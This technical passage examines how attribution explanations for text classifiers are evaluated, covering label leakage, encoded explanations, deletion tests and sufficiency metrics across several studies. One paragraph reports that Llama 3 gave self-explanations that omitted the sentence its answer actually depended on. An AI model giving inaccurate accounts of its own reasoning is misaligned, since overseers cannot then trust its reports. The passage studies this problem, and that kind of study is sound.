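$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log F(y\mid x_{\mathrm{top}_n(e(x))})\right]\leq\mathbb{E}\left[\log F(y\mid x)\right]$$

The explanation is then just a processed version of the input, and processing can't add information about the label. The same is true of methods that explain the predicted class $\hat y$, because the model computes $\hat y$ from the input.

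**Explaining the predicted class can overstate the prediction.** For some inputs, the selected features make the predicted class look more likely than the whole input does:

$$F(\hat y\mid x_{\mathrm{top}_n(e(x,\hat y))})>F(\hat y\mid x)$$

Suppose a model predicts from a patient's notes that the patient will die, but gives this a probability of only 52 percent. A doctor who reads only the passages that support the prediction will miss the evidence against it, some of which might affect treatment.

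### "But the vectors never use the true labels"

Arras and colleagues call their procedure unsupervised because they explained the predicted class rather than the true one. This is a good answer to the objection that the true labels leaked into the vectors. The second result supports it, since such vectors can't, on average, contain more information about the true group than the post itself does.

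But the random patterns satisfy the same condition, since they depend only on the post, through the predicted group, and they still reach 80 percent. So the result limits how much an explanation can reveal about the label, but it doesn't show that the information came from the right words.

The predicted class also matches the true one four-fifths of the time, because the classifier learned from labelled posts. Only the LRP weights can reflect this prediction, so comparing them with TF-IDF weights is uneven. Testers could make the comparison fairer by adding the random pattern for the predicted class to each TF-IDF vector. If LRP still did better, its advantage would have to come from something other than the predicted class.

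Separation that comes from the class label does no harm when the goal is to sort or search documents, because the predicted class is available in real use. It becomes a problem when researchers take good sorting as evidence that the attribution method found the words the model relied on.

### How large the leak is in practice

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath tested seven class-dependent methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on electrocardiograms, retinal images and hospital discharge summaries. For each method, they kept the top $n$ percent of features, increased $n$ from 0 to 100, and recorded how well a separate model predicted the true label. They had trained this model on randomly masked inputs so it could handle missing features.

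When the methods explained the true class, many of them beat the full input on all three datasets using a subset of the features. The separate model's errors could also cause this, for example if it handles short inputs better than long ones. To check, the researchers ran two methods that provably can't leak the label on average. These also beat the full input slightly in two cases, which gives a rough estimate of the error. The class-dependent methods beat it by more, so most of their advantage was probably due to leakage.

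One of the two leak-free methods is SHAP-KL, which needs no target class. It values a set of features $s$ by how closely the model's probabilities for all classes match those for the full input:

$$v_x(s)=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x_s)\right)$$

The highest possible value is 0, for a perfect match. A feature's score is the average change in this value when the feature is added to different sets of the other features. Suppose a model gives a post about astronauts' health a 52 percent chance of being from sci.space and a 48 percent chance of being from sci.med. If "orbit" alone would give 95 and 5 percent, its value is −0.77. If adding "patient" would change the probabilities to 55 and 45 percent, the value would rise to −0.002. SHAP-KL therefore gives "patient" credit for bringing the probabilities back near an even split, whereas a method that explains sci.space would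 give the word a negative score or leave it out of the top features.

The researchers also compared the methods when the class-dependent ones explained the predicted class. They averaged the log-likelihood of the true label over all values of $n$; higher is better. Methods that consider all classes did best on electrocardiograms (−0.068, against −0.069 for the best class-dependent method) and on retinal images (−1.400 against −1.443). On the discharge summaries, the only text in the main experiments, LIME scored slightly higher than SHAP-KL (−0.614 against −0.618), but the confidence intervals overlap. Avoiding a target class therefore brought no measurable benefit for text on this score.

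SHAP-KL would not fully solve the problem for document vectors either. If the model is certain of its prediction, the value of a set of features reduces to the log-probability of the predicted class. SHAP-KL then explains the predicted class, so its vectors could cluster by prediction too.

### Explanations that work as a code

An explanation can reveal the answer even when the method isn't given a class. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied methods that train two networks together. One network selects the important parts of an input, and the other predicts the label from those parts. With a method called L2X, the second network recognised 96.0 percent of handwritten digits from a single pixel. One pixel can't contain that much information about a digit. The first network had already recognised the digit and encoded the answer in the position of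 the pixel it selected.

To detect such codes, the researchers built EVAL-X, a network that learns to predict the label from randomly selected parts, so it has no chance to learn the code. Its accuracy on the same single pixels was 11.4 percent, close to guessing. The researchers also proposed REAL-X, which trains its second network on random selections in the same way. REAL-X's accuracy was 93.8 percent by its own measure and 86.7 percent under EVAL-X. *Hide&Seek* (2026) shows that L2X and a related method, INVASE, can leak under broader conditions than the 2021 proofs covered.

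The neighbours' vote in the EPI has no such protection, because it compares explanation vectors with each other. Vectors that encode the class label in a shared pattern can therefore score well. Testers could borrow the idea behind EVAL-X and use equal-weight vectors as the neighbours, with LRP vectors only for the posts to be classified. Random patterns would then fail, because they don't resemble the equal-weight vector of any post. The test might be too strict, though, since negative weights can also move an LRP vector far from every equal-weight vector, even when it doesn't encode the label.

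EVAL-X can also give high scores to fake explanations. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) made fake explanations for a classifier of movie reviews. They highlighted the words in each review that were most typical of the predicted label in the training data, using no other information from the classifier. EVAL-X reached 83.7 percent accuracy from ten highlighted words and 92.4 percent from a hundred, compared with 92.5 percent for the classifier itself.

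This is the closest published counterpart to the random patterns, but it is harder to spot because the highlighted words look sensible. A newsgroup version would highlight "orbit" and "shuttle" in every post that the classifier puts in sci.space, even if the classifier had relied on the name "henry". The summary vectors would probably cluster well.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a formal definition of such codes. Suppose a method selects the words $v$, which have the values $a$, and let $E_v$ be 1 if the method chose exactly these words and 0 otherwise. The explanation encodes the label $y$ if, for some such selections,

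$$y\not\perp E_v\mid x_v=a$$

The method's choice of these words provides information about the label beyond what the words themselves provide. For example, a method might highlight a patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour if it isn't. Neither feature is a symptom, but a reader who knows the rule can make the diagnosis. Puli and colleagues treat label leakage as a related but separate problem, in which the method has access to the observed label.

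They also found encoding in explanations written by a language model, Llama 3. They gave it short reviews that described the reviewer's day with one adjective and a movie with another. A final sentence either left the review as it was or told the reader to swap the adjectives. They asked Llama 3 to predict the sentiment and list every word it had based its prediction on. For more than 70 percent of the reviews, it listed the adjective that applied to the movie but not the final sentence, even though the choice of adjective depended on that sentence.

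Puli and colleagues' measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score. They proved that a large enough penalty puts every encoding explanation below every non-encoding one. In practice, trained models estimate the probabilities, so the measure can still make mistakes. The Llama 3 explanations scored −2.78, far below the −0.69 that guessing between two equally common labels would get.

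The vector for one part of an input may also contain information from the rest of the input. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) tested image classifiers that explain their decisions by pointing to parts of the image. Computing the vectors from the parts alone reduced one classifier's accuracy on pictures of pets from 93.3 to 60.8 percent. Word vectors from the later layers of a transformer have the same problem, since they contain information from other words in the text.

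### Perfect accuracy on a bank's reports

Xiong and colleagues, who averaged weighted word vectors, got some of the most striking separation results for text. Besides the Yelp reviews, they used complaints about financial products and a bank's reports on whether customers posed a high or low financial risk. These are the accuracies, in percent, of the four classifiers that predicted each document's class from its vector:

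| Documents | Weights | kNN | SVM | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | Equal | 72.5 | 51.25 | 69.5 | 77 |
| Yelp reviews | LRP | 92.75 | 91.5 | 91.75 | 93.5 |
| Yelp reviews | Gradient | 69.25 | 65.25 | 57.75 | 69.75 |
| Complaints | Equal | 25.74 | 12.87 | 26.05 | 29.94 |
| Complaints | LRP | 58.38 | 23.65 | 44.01 | 54.19 |
| Complaints | Gradient | 58.38 | 23.65 | 43.41 | 51.80 |
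| Bank reports | Equal | 94.59 | 54.05 | 86.48 | 97.29 |
| Bank reports | LRP | 100 | 100 | 97.29 | 100 |
| Bank reports | Gradient | 94.59 | 54.05 | 91.89 | 91.89 |

On validation data, the convolutional networks being explained had an accuracy of 95.27 percent for the Yelp reviews, 85.45 percent for the complaints and 94.82 percent for the bank reports.

On the bank reports, three of the four classifiers were perfect with LRP weights, outperforming the network that LRP was explaining. We would expect this if the true class had leaked into the vectors, but the perfect scores are weak evidence of leakage because the test apparently had only 37 reports. A classifier as accurate as the network would get them all right about 14 percent of the time by luck. The scores are also weak evidence for LRP, because a random forest with equal weights got 36 of the 37 right.

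Xiong and colleagues don't make clear which class they explained. Their description of the LRP weights suggests they explained the true class, but their coloured examples show scores for the positive class in both a positive and a negative review, which suggests they explained the same class for every review.

The results on the complaints dataset give reason to doubt that the weights strongly leak the class label. If the true class had been easy to read from the weights, the classifiers should have come close to 100 percent accuracy there too, but the best result was 58.38 percent, far below the network's own accuracy. LRP and gradient weights also did equally well on this dataset with kNN and the SVM, so LRP's large lead on the Yelp reviews does not hold across datasets.

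Xiong and colleagues also changed the network's input. They took documents that the network had classified correctly, found the components of the word vectors with the highest total scores for the true class, and set those components to zero throughout the document. This is how many documents the network still got right, in percent, after losing 150 components:

| Documents | Random components | Highest gradient scores | Highest LRP scores |
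|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 92.7 | 96.4 | 2.1 |
| Negative reviews | 92.35 | 98.05 | 95.65 |
| High-risk customers | 98.79 | 100 | 89 |
| Low-risk customers | 100 | 95.18 | 6.02 |

For positive reviews and low-risk customers, LRP clearly found components that the network relied on. For negative reviews, removing the components with the highest LRP scores did less damage than removing random ones. The network may default to "negative" when it has little evidence, so removing evidence would do little harm to its classification of negative reviews. An average over both classes would have hidden this difference.

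Leakage would not easily explain another of their results. The researchers took 415 complaints that the network had correctly assigned to bank accounts and removed the 15 filters with the highest LRP scores for that class. The network then assigned 42 of the complaints to credit cards. When the researchers instead removed the filters that favoured bank accounts most strongly over credit cards, it assigned 367 there. Gradient scores worked about as well, with 87 complaints reassigned to credit cards after the first kind of removal and 389 after the second. Scores that merely repeated the class label would not have shown which filters to remove.

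### Controls that separate the label from the words

Researchers can find out how much of the separation comes from the class by removing one possible source at a time:

| Control | What it removes | What can still separate the classes |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed target for all documents | The choice of target | The words, and how strongly the model favours the target |
| Scores shuffled among each document's words | The match between words and scores | The vocabulary, the target, and the size and sign of the scores |
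| A random pattern per predicted class | The words | Only the predicted class |
| A network with randomised weights | Everything the network learned | The vocabulary, and the target if it varies between documents |

Arras and colleagues fixed the target class for another purpose, explaining sci.space for every test post to find that newsgroup's strongest words. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath also consider explaining a fixed class a legitimate use of class-dependent methods, for example to learn which parts of a molecule make a model predict that it will stop bacteria from growing. They leave open how best to evaluate such explanations.

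Even with a fixed target, the model's prediction can still affect the vectors. Suppose two reviews have nearly the same equal-weight vector, but the model's score for "positive" is 3 for one and −3 for the other. A useless attribution method could divide each score evenly among the words. This would satisfy LRP's conservation rule but give the reviews nearly opposite vectors, almost as far apart as vectors of length 1 can be. If Xiong and colleagues used a fixed target, this effect could explain part of LRP's success on the Yelp reviews. Testers can measure it by including the even split as another baseline.

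The permutation test that shuffles scores within each post also works as a control for leakage, because every post keeps its target class and its total score. With element-wise weights, testers should move each word's whole list of 300 scores to another word. If the vectors still cluster, the lists probably share a pattern that depends on the target class, much like the random patterns. But this control would not detect the fake explanations of Hsia and colleagues, because they highlight words that really are typical of the class.

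**Assigning a random pattern to each class** shows what score is possible from the predicted class alone. Hewitt and Liang introduced a similar check for probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal vectors. In their control tasks, every word gets a random label. If a probe can learn these labels about as well as the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones is little evidence about the model.

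Even good explanations may not beat the random patterns on overall accuracy, because faithful explanations reproduce the model's mistakes. Testers can avoid this problem by choosing each post's neighbours only from posts with the same predicted class. All random patterns within such a group are identical, so they can't help find the misclassified posts. LRP vectors might, if the model's reasons for wrongly putting posts in sci.space differed from its reasons for rightly putting others there.

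In the randomised-weights control, testers replace the network's learned weights with random numbers and compute the scores again. Adebayo and colleagues published such checks for images in 2018. According to a 2021 study by Jethani and colleagues, those checks showed that even random model parameters and random targets gave explanations that seemed acceptable. If newsgroup vectors separate equally well with a random network, the separation can't be due to anything the network learned.

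With a random network, using the same target class for every text shows how much separation the words produce without any training. A tester might instead use the trained network's predictions as targets, because the random network's own predictions are meaningless. But each class in the random network has its own random output weights, which can leave a different pattern in the scores for each class and so recreate the random-pattern experiment.

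## Testing the scores against the model itself

A separation score depends only on the document vectors and their labels, so the tester doesn't use the classifier again after computing the attribution scores. If the attribution scores highlight words typical of each newsgroup, the posts will separate well whether or not the classifier relied on those words. The tester has to change the post and run the classifier again to find out whether it did.

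A neural network might, like the SVM, recognise many sci.space posts by the name "henry". If one attribution method highlights "orbit" in such a post and another highlights "henry", the first will probably produce tidier clusters, because the word vector for "orbit" lies near those of other space words. But if deleting "orbit" lowers the class score from 5 to 4.8 and deleting "henry" lowers it from 5 to 1, the second method is more faithful.

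### Deleting words in order of their scores

Arras and colleagues ran tests of this kind in both of their newsgroup papers, following earlier work on images. They divided the 4,963 test posts that had at least 100 words after cleaning into those the network had classified correctly and those it had misclassified, and tested each group separately. They computed the attribution scores once, on the complete post. They then deleted up to 50 words, one at a time, by replacing their word vectors with zeros, and recorded the network's accuracy as the number of deletions grew.

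They deleted words in three different orders:

| Posts | Target class | Deleted first | Effect of good scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | True class | Highest scores | Accuracy falls quickly |
| Wrongly classified | True class | Lowest scores | Accuracy rises quickly |
| Wrongly classified | Predicted class | Highest scores | Accuracy rises quickly |

Only *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* uses the last order. This order removes the words that led the network to the wrong group, so a tester can choose them without knowing the right group. In the same paper, Arras and colleagues also repeated the tests on all three of their networks.

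LRP changed the accuracy most in all three deletion orders. On correctly classified posts, deleting the words with the highest SA scores lowered accuracy faster than deleting random words, but more slowly than deleting those with the highest LRP scores. When the researchers started from the lowest scores, SA did worse than random deletion. The lowest SA scores are mostly zeros, which mark words with no effect, whereas the lowest LRP scores mark evidence against the target class.

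That last comparison was bound to favour LRP, because SA scores have no sign. Deleting words from the top of the ranking is a fairer test, since both methods are supposed to put influential words there, and LRP did better on that too. The researchers illustrate the effect of the missing sign with a space post in which LRP gave the word "ride" a strongly negative score for every target class shown except the motorcycle group, while SA highlighted it weakly as relevant.

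Random deletion is an essential control in these tests. Accuracy starts at 100 percent for the correctly classified posts and at 0 percent for the others, so any change makes the scores look good. Even a network reduced to guessing among twenty groups would get about 5 percent of the misclassified posts right. Arras and colleagues repeated the random deletions ten times, and the standard deviation of the accuracy stayed below 1.41 percentage points. They also tried deleting only words that have a word2vec vector, since the other words were already zeros, but this made almost no difference.

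A curve can also be steep because of the model rather than the scores. The networks whose filters cover two or three adjacent words lost accuracy faster than the one whose filters cover single words, probably because deleting a word also disrupts the phrase around it. So curves from different models can't be compared. Each curve also averages over posts that lose very different shares of their words. Deleting fifty words removes half of a 100-word post but an eighth of a 400-word post. The test also excludes posts shorter than 100 words, which made up a third of the total.

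### What a ranking leaves out

A deletion test uses only the order of the scores, so squaring SA's gradient norm changed the PCA plot but not the deletion curve. The size of a score determines how much its word contributes to the document vector, but a good deletion result doesn't show that the sizes are right.

Arras and colleagues also deleted words by their word-level scores, but their clearest clusters and highest EPIs came from element-wise weighting. Two methods could divide a word's score among its 300 components differently and still get the same deletion curve. Xiong and colleagues came closer to testing component scores by setting whole components to zero throughout a document.

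### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For a fixed set of highlighted words, two common measures reduce the test to a single comparison. DeYoung and colleagues introduced them in 2020, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define them as follows. Let $s(x)$ be the model's probability for the class it predicted from the full text $x$, and let $R$ be the highlighted words. Then

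$$\text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x\text{ without }R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(\text{only }R)$$

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means that removing the highlighted words weakens the prediction. But a low sufficiency score is good, because it means the highlighted words alone support the prediction almost as well as the full text does.

Here are two invented examples, a post about a shuttle launch and a review that calls a film "not good":

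| Highlighted words | Full text | Without them | Only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "orbit", "shuttle" | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| "not" | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

In the space post, "orbit" and "shuttle" are enough for the prediction, but the post has many other space words that can replace them. Comprehensiveness is therefore close to zero, although the model may well have used both words. In the review, removing "not" sharply lowers the prediction's probability, but the word provides very little evidence by itself. The highlights in the space post would therefore look worthless if only comprehensiveness were measured, and those in the review would look poor if only sufficiency were.

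### Three criteria that disagree

Shanklin and colleagues show that such conflicts can be sharp. They add a third criterion, infidelity, which uses the scores themselves, not just the selected words. The tester alters the input, uses the attribution scores to predict how much the output will change, and squares the difference between the predicted and actual change. Infidelity is the average of these squares, so lower is better.

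Their example has four features, which we can think of as words A, B, C and D. With all four words, the model's score is 20. Removing A alone lowers it by 12, and removing B, C or D alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. The score is 1 if only A and B remain, 7 if only B and C remain, and 6 if only C and D remain. Three explanations of this output give the following results, with the best value for each criterion in bold:

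| Scores for A, B, C, D | Top two words | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A, B | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B, C | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C, D | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different row does best on each criterion. The top row exactly predicts the effect of removing any single word, so its infidelity is 0. The middle row's errors are 10, 1, 1 and 0, so its infidelity, the average of their squares, is 25.5. But the top row does worst on the other two criteria, because A matters only in combination with C or D. Without C and D, A and B are worth only 1 point.

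The model in the example isn't especially strange, since adding a word never lowers its score. But Shanklin and colleagues built it to prove that the criteria can conflict, and it doesn't show how often they conflict on real text.

They argue that the disagreement is not a measurement error. A set of highlighted words can mean "the prediction depends on these words" or "these words are enough for the prediction", and calling an explanation faithful doesn't specify which one is meant. The tester has to choose a criterion that fits the explanation's purpose and justify the choice.

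Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A procedure from Wells Fargo researchers would split the joint effect equally, giving the first two factors 2 points each, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor named in the notice. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

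Ranking factors by their individual effects can also be wrong. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. Likewise, removing only "orbit" or only "shuttle" from the space post changes nothing, so neither word gets credit.

The same reasoning can guide the choice of test for newsgroup posts. Someone who wants to know which words misled the classifier should delete words and see whether the mistake goes away. Sufficiency is the more natural test for a document summary vector, because the vector represents a post by its highlighted words alone.

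### Text with holes in it

All these tests run the model on damaged text. A post with 50 missing words is unlike anything people write, so a sudden drop in accuracy may come from the damage rather than the loss of evidence.

Arras and colleagues have a partial defence. They represented words without a word2vec vector by zeros, so their training data already contained gaps of roughly this kind, though probably few posts in which half the words were gaps. The random baseline also helps, because it deletes the same number of words. If LRP deletions do more harm than random ones, the number of gaps can't be the reason, but their location could be, for example if removing the words LRP selects breaks up more phrases.

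A more thorough solution is to train the model itself on text with gaps. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) say an attribution is faithful only if it predicts the effect of an intervention and the model was trained on inputs altered in that way. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns by restoring text in which a mask token replaces a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all. The tester can then measure a token's influence by masking it, which produces the kind of input the model was trained on.

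Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. But it also has a built-in layer of human-readable concepts, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much training with masks lowers performance. Random masks also rarely remove all the evidence while leaving the rest of the text intact. If ten words in a passage carry the evidence and training masks half of all words, it hides all ten only about once in a thousand passages. The model may still handle such cases well, but they are rarer in training than the method suggests.

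This approach doesn't work for a classifier that already exists. In that case, testers can delete the highest-scoring words from the whole dataset and train a new classifier on what is left. ROAR, a benchmark for image models, works this way. The new classifier has been trained on text with gaps, but this method creates two other problems.

In ROAR, the retrained classifier may not rely on the same words as the original. If the original relied on "orbit" and the tester deletes that word everywhere, the new classifier can learn to use "moon" and be just as accurate. The test then shows whether the remaining text still contains information about the topic, not whether the original classifier relied on the deleted word. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their framework because it changes the model as well as the input.

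The other problem is that the new classifier can learn from the gaps. Suppose a useless method gives its highest scores to the first ten words of every space post and the last ten words of every medical post. After deletion, the position of the gap reveals the topic, so a retrained classifier could be almost perfect without using any of the remaining words. This high accuracy would make the method look bad in a test that deletes the highest-scoring words, but a test that keeps only those words would make it look excellent for the same reason. The pixel whose position encoded a handwritten digit is an extreme example of this problem.

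Random masks solve the second problem, because their positions carry no information about the class. Testers can train a separate model, called a surrogate, on randomly masked posts and use it to judge all the attribution methods. Jethani and colleagues did this in their study of label leakage. Testers can train the surrogate to reproduce the original classifier's outputs instead of the true labels, which keeps it closer to that classifier.

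The surrogate is still a different model, so it may agree with the original on complete posts but react differently to posts with gaps. Testers can't easily check this, because they built the surrogate to avoid trusting the original on such posts. Running both tests is a sensible compromise, since one uses the real model on unfamiliar inputs and the other uses a substitute on familiar ones. If LRP beats SA in both, neither the unfamiliar text nor the surrogate's differences from the original are a likely explanation.

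Another option is to fill the gaps with plausible words from a language model. The text then looks normal, but the language model may put the evidence back, for example by replacing "orbit" with "space".

### Keeping the same amount of text

Deletion tests usually remove the same number of words for every attribution method. Some newer tests let the number differ between methods, and Huang and Chan show that this can distort the results.

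They started from "soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness by Zhao and Shan. Instead of keeping a fixed set of words, these keep each token at random, with a probability equal to its attribution score on a scale from 0 to 1. A token with a score of 0.8 survives in 80 percent of the trials. For comprehensiveness, the score is the probability of removal. The idea was to make the damage gentler and to use the sizes of the scores as well as their order. The tester then measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token move. If $H_0$ is the distance they move when the whole input is blank, the two measures are

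$$\text{soft sufficiency}=\frac{\max(0,\,H_0-H_{\text{kept}})}{H_0}\qquad\text{soft comprehensiveness}=\frac{H_{\text{removed}}}{H_0}$$

Higher values are better for both. The trouble is that a method with high scores on average keeps more of the text, and more text nearly always supports the prediction better. These are some of the results for Llama on movie reviews:

| Attribution method | Average number of words kept | Soft sufficiency |
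|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Plain gradients | 21 | 0.087 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second, well ahead of several established methods, because they kept so many words. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention and also benefited from keeping a lot of text. Value Zeroing, which blanks out tokens inside the model and records the effect, came last after keeping only 8 words.

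To correct this, Huang and Chan raise every score to a power $\alpha$, which they choose separately for each method and text so that the average equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens. For example, the scores 0.81, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01 average about 0.26. With $\alpha=0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.4. Their order doesn't change, but the method now keeps 40 percent of the tokens on average, like any other method with that target. The researchers repeated the test for targets from 5 to 95 percent, with 15 random trials for each, and summarised the results as the area under the curve. They used 8-billion-parameter Llama and 7-billion-parameter Mistral models on three classification datasets and two text-generation datasets.

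With this control, random scores fell to last place on soft sufficiency for both models, as they should, but no attribution method was clearly the best. On soft comprehensiveness, Grad-ELLM had the highest average for both models, 0.919 and 0.520. Random scores averaged 0.779 and 0.499, beating at least two attribution methods for each model.

Grad-ELLM's win is less solid than it looks. Its 0.919 average depends heavily on one dataset of yes/no questions. Without that dataset, raw attention weights, Value Zeroing and DeepLIFT would all average higher than Grad-ELLM for that model. Huang and Chan also used these same measures to choose how many of the model's layers Grad-ELLM should use for each dataset, while most competing methods ran with default settings.

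Another problem visible in the curves is that the attribution methods beat random scores mainly when the test kept or removed more than half of the tokens. The researchers don't know whether this is because the models need a lot of context to do the task at all, or because the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order. A wrong order would mislead anyone who looks only at the top few highlighted words. The methods did better on the ordinary deletion test, which Huang and Chan also ran. With nearly all of them, deletion changed the models' answers more often than random deletion did.

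### Cases with a known answer

If an attribution method does badly in a test on natural text, its scores may be wrong, or the test may be too crude to detect that they are right. Researchers can tell which by building cases where they know what should change the output.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested attribution scores against GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They attributed sentiment to the model's internal features instead of words. They got these features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a list of features (here 32,768), most of which are zero for any given text. A small classifier used the features to predict whether a sentence from a movie review was positive, and SHAP and other methods scored how much each feature contributed to its output. To measure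 a feature's actual effect, the researchers changed it inside GPT-2 and checked how much this shifted the probability of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

On natural sentences, the attribution scores matched these measured effects poorly. With a neural network as the small classifier, the sizes of the SHAP scores and of the effects had a rank correlation of only 0.28, and the signs of the scores did not reliably predict the direction of the effects. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a third gradient method agreed with one another much better, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, which suggests that methods can agree without being right.

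The researchers then made pairs of sentences that differ by a known edit. For one set, they took sentences with exactly one word from a list of sentiment words and deleted that word. For the other, they took sentences without any such word and added a clause such as "it was wonderful." They first checked how often these edits moved GPT-2's preference in the expected direction. This happened for 77 percent of the deletions and 70 percent of the insertions, so the measurement worked but was far from perfect.

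Next they checked whether the attribution methods gave high scores to the features that the edit had changed. They used AUROC, the probability that a changed feature has a higher score than an unchanged one, for which guessing gives 0.5:

| Scores | Word deleted | Clause added |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP for the individual sentence | 0.520 | 0.792 |
| SHAP averaged over many sentences | 0.509 | 0.792 |
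| Weights of the small classifier | 0.503 | 0.610 |

The methods found added sentiment fairly well but were no better than guessing when the sentiment word was missing. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion causes many changes across the features, each too small to detect. They also warn against two mistakes that would have ruined the comparison. Using the original sentence as SHAP's reference input would have made the scores proportional to the change, so SHAP would always have found it. Choosing the unchanged features from those with the highest SHAP scores would have pushed the result towards zero.

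The averaged and individual SHAP scores both reached 0.792, even though the averaged scores are the same for every sentence and so contain no information about the particular one being explained. A fixed list of features that usually matter for sentiment was enough to pass. After an insertion, however, the individual scores correlated better with the measured effect of each feature, at 0.54 against 0.46.

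*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a language model receives two passages that contradict both each other and what it learned in training. One passage might place the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara, and the other in Calgary. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the first passage, so a faithful explanation should highlight words there. In a variant, one passage is about something else. The researchers tested five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four datasets.

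The researchers compared four methods. Feature ablation replaces one token at a time and records the effect on the answer. Integrated Gradients and attention weights are the standard versions. The fourth method, MechLight, is their own and uses attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. It looks for the head that most favours the model's answer over the competing one and highlights the tokens that head attends to.

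The main measure was whether the five highest-ranked tokens favoured the passage the model used. MechLight did best overall, followed by feature ablation. The researchers also calculated how much the top scores reduced uncertainty about which passage the model used. A perfect explanation would remove all of it. MechLight removed 24.9 percent and feature ablation 17.9 percent. Integrated Gradients and attention weights removed less and often failed to favour either passage. No method pointed to the right passage in every setting, and all did worse with long passages.

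In long texts, each method was also biased towards one position. Attention weights and MechLight tended to highlight the earlier passage, while feature ablation and Integrated Gradients tended to highlight the later one, next to the question. The bias persisted when the researchers swapped the passages. A method that always highlights the later passage is right whenever the model uses that passage, so a single average could hide the bias completely. Sun and colleagues found it because they reported results separately for answers from each passage.

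The researchers were surprised that Integrated Gradients and attention weights did so badly, because both had scored high on the usual tests of removing highlighted words (comprehensiveness) or keeping only those words (sufficiency). This suggests that a good score on those tests doesn't guarantee that a method can identify the source of an answer. But the evidence is mixed, because the researchers also took the success of feature ablation and MechLight as a sign that the two kinds of test are linked.

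Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the word "Ankara" appears in only one of the passages. A program that searched the text for the model's answer would point to the right passage every time, without any access to the model. MechLight also requires both candidate answers in advance, and ordinary documents don't come with a list of them.

Tests with known answers are better at exposing bad methods than at confirming good ones. An attribution method that can't identify which of two contradictory passages a model used is unlikely to do better on a newsgroup post in which dozens of words point to the same topic. But a method that passes has succeeded only on a case with one decisive clue, while most documents have many overlapping clues. The numbers generalize even less, because the 0.792 comes from one layer of one small model and from added clauses that all follow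 the same pattern.

Carrying over the design is more useful. For the newsgroup classifier, a tester could join half of a sci.space post to half of a sci.med post and explain both classes. The scores for sci.space should be concentrated in the space half and those for sci.med in the medical half, and swapping the halves would reveal any bias toward a position. The halves would be an imperfect answer key, since a medical post may mention a shuttle, but the text would come from real posts with all their redundancy. The tester should also score the text with a simple list of each group's typical words for comparison. If the list does as well as LRP, the test can't show whether LRP reflects what the classifier did or only which words usually go with the topic.

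## Reading the plot, the separation score and the deletion test together

A plot, a separation score and a deletion result for the same attribution method often disagree. Some disagreements are easy to explain, because a plot leaves out most of the vector space and a separation score is computed without rerunning the classifier. Others reveal a fault in the method or in one of the tests.

### A good classifier and a shapeless plot

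Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022), in *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*, studied a disagreement between plots and classifiers. They tested whether the language models BERT and GPT-2 represent a sentence's ambiguity, complexity and grammaticality by training a small neural network, called a probe, to predict each trait from 768-number vectors taken from every layer. These vectors come straight from the models, without attribution scores, but they raise the same problem of interpretation as document summary vectors.

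The ambiguity experiment used 461 image captions with ambiguous verbs and 461 random captions. The probe's accuracy was consistently above the 50 percent expected from guessing, but a classifier that used only TF-IDF values did about as well. In one case, with vectors from BERT's first layer, the probe reached 58 percent and TF-IDF 66 percent. With 922 sentences, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the 58 percent is probably not luck. But the probe may have just picked up some of the words that differ between the two sets of captions. Its accuracy is therefore not evidence that BERT represents ambiguity, though BERT may still do so.

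The probe clearly beat TF-IDF on complexity. However, the complex English sentences averaged about 25 words and the simple ones about 14, and the researchers concede that length alone could explain the result. TF-IDF controls well for telltale words but poorly for length, so a classifier given only the length of each sentence would have been a better control here.

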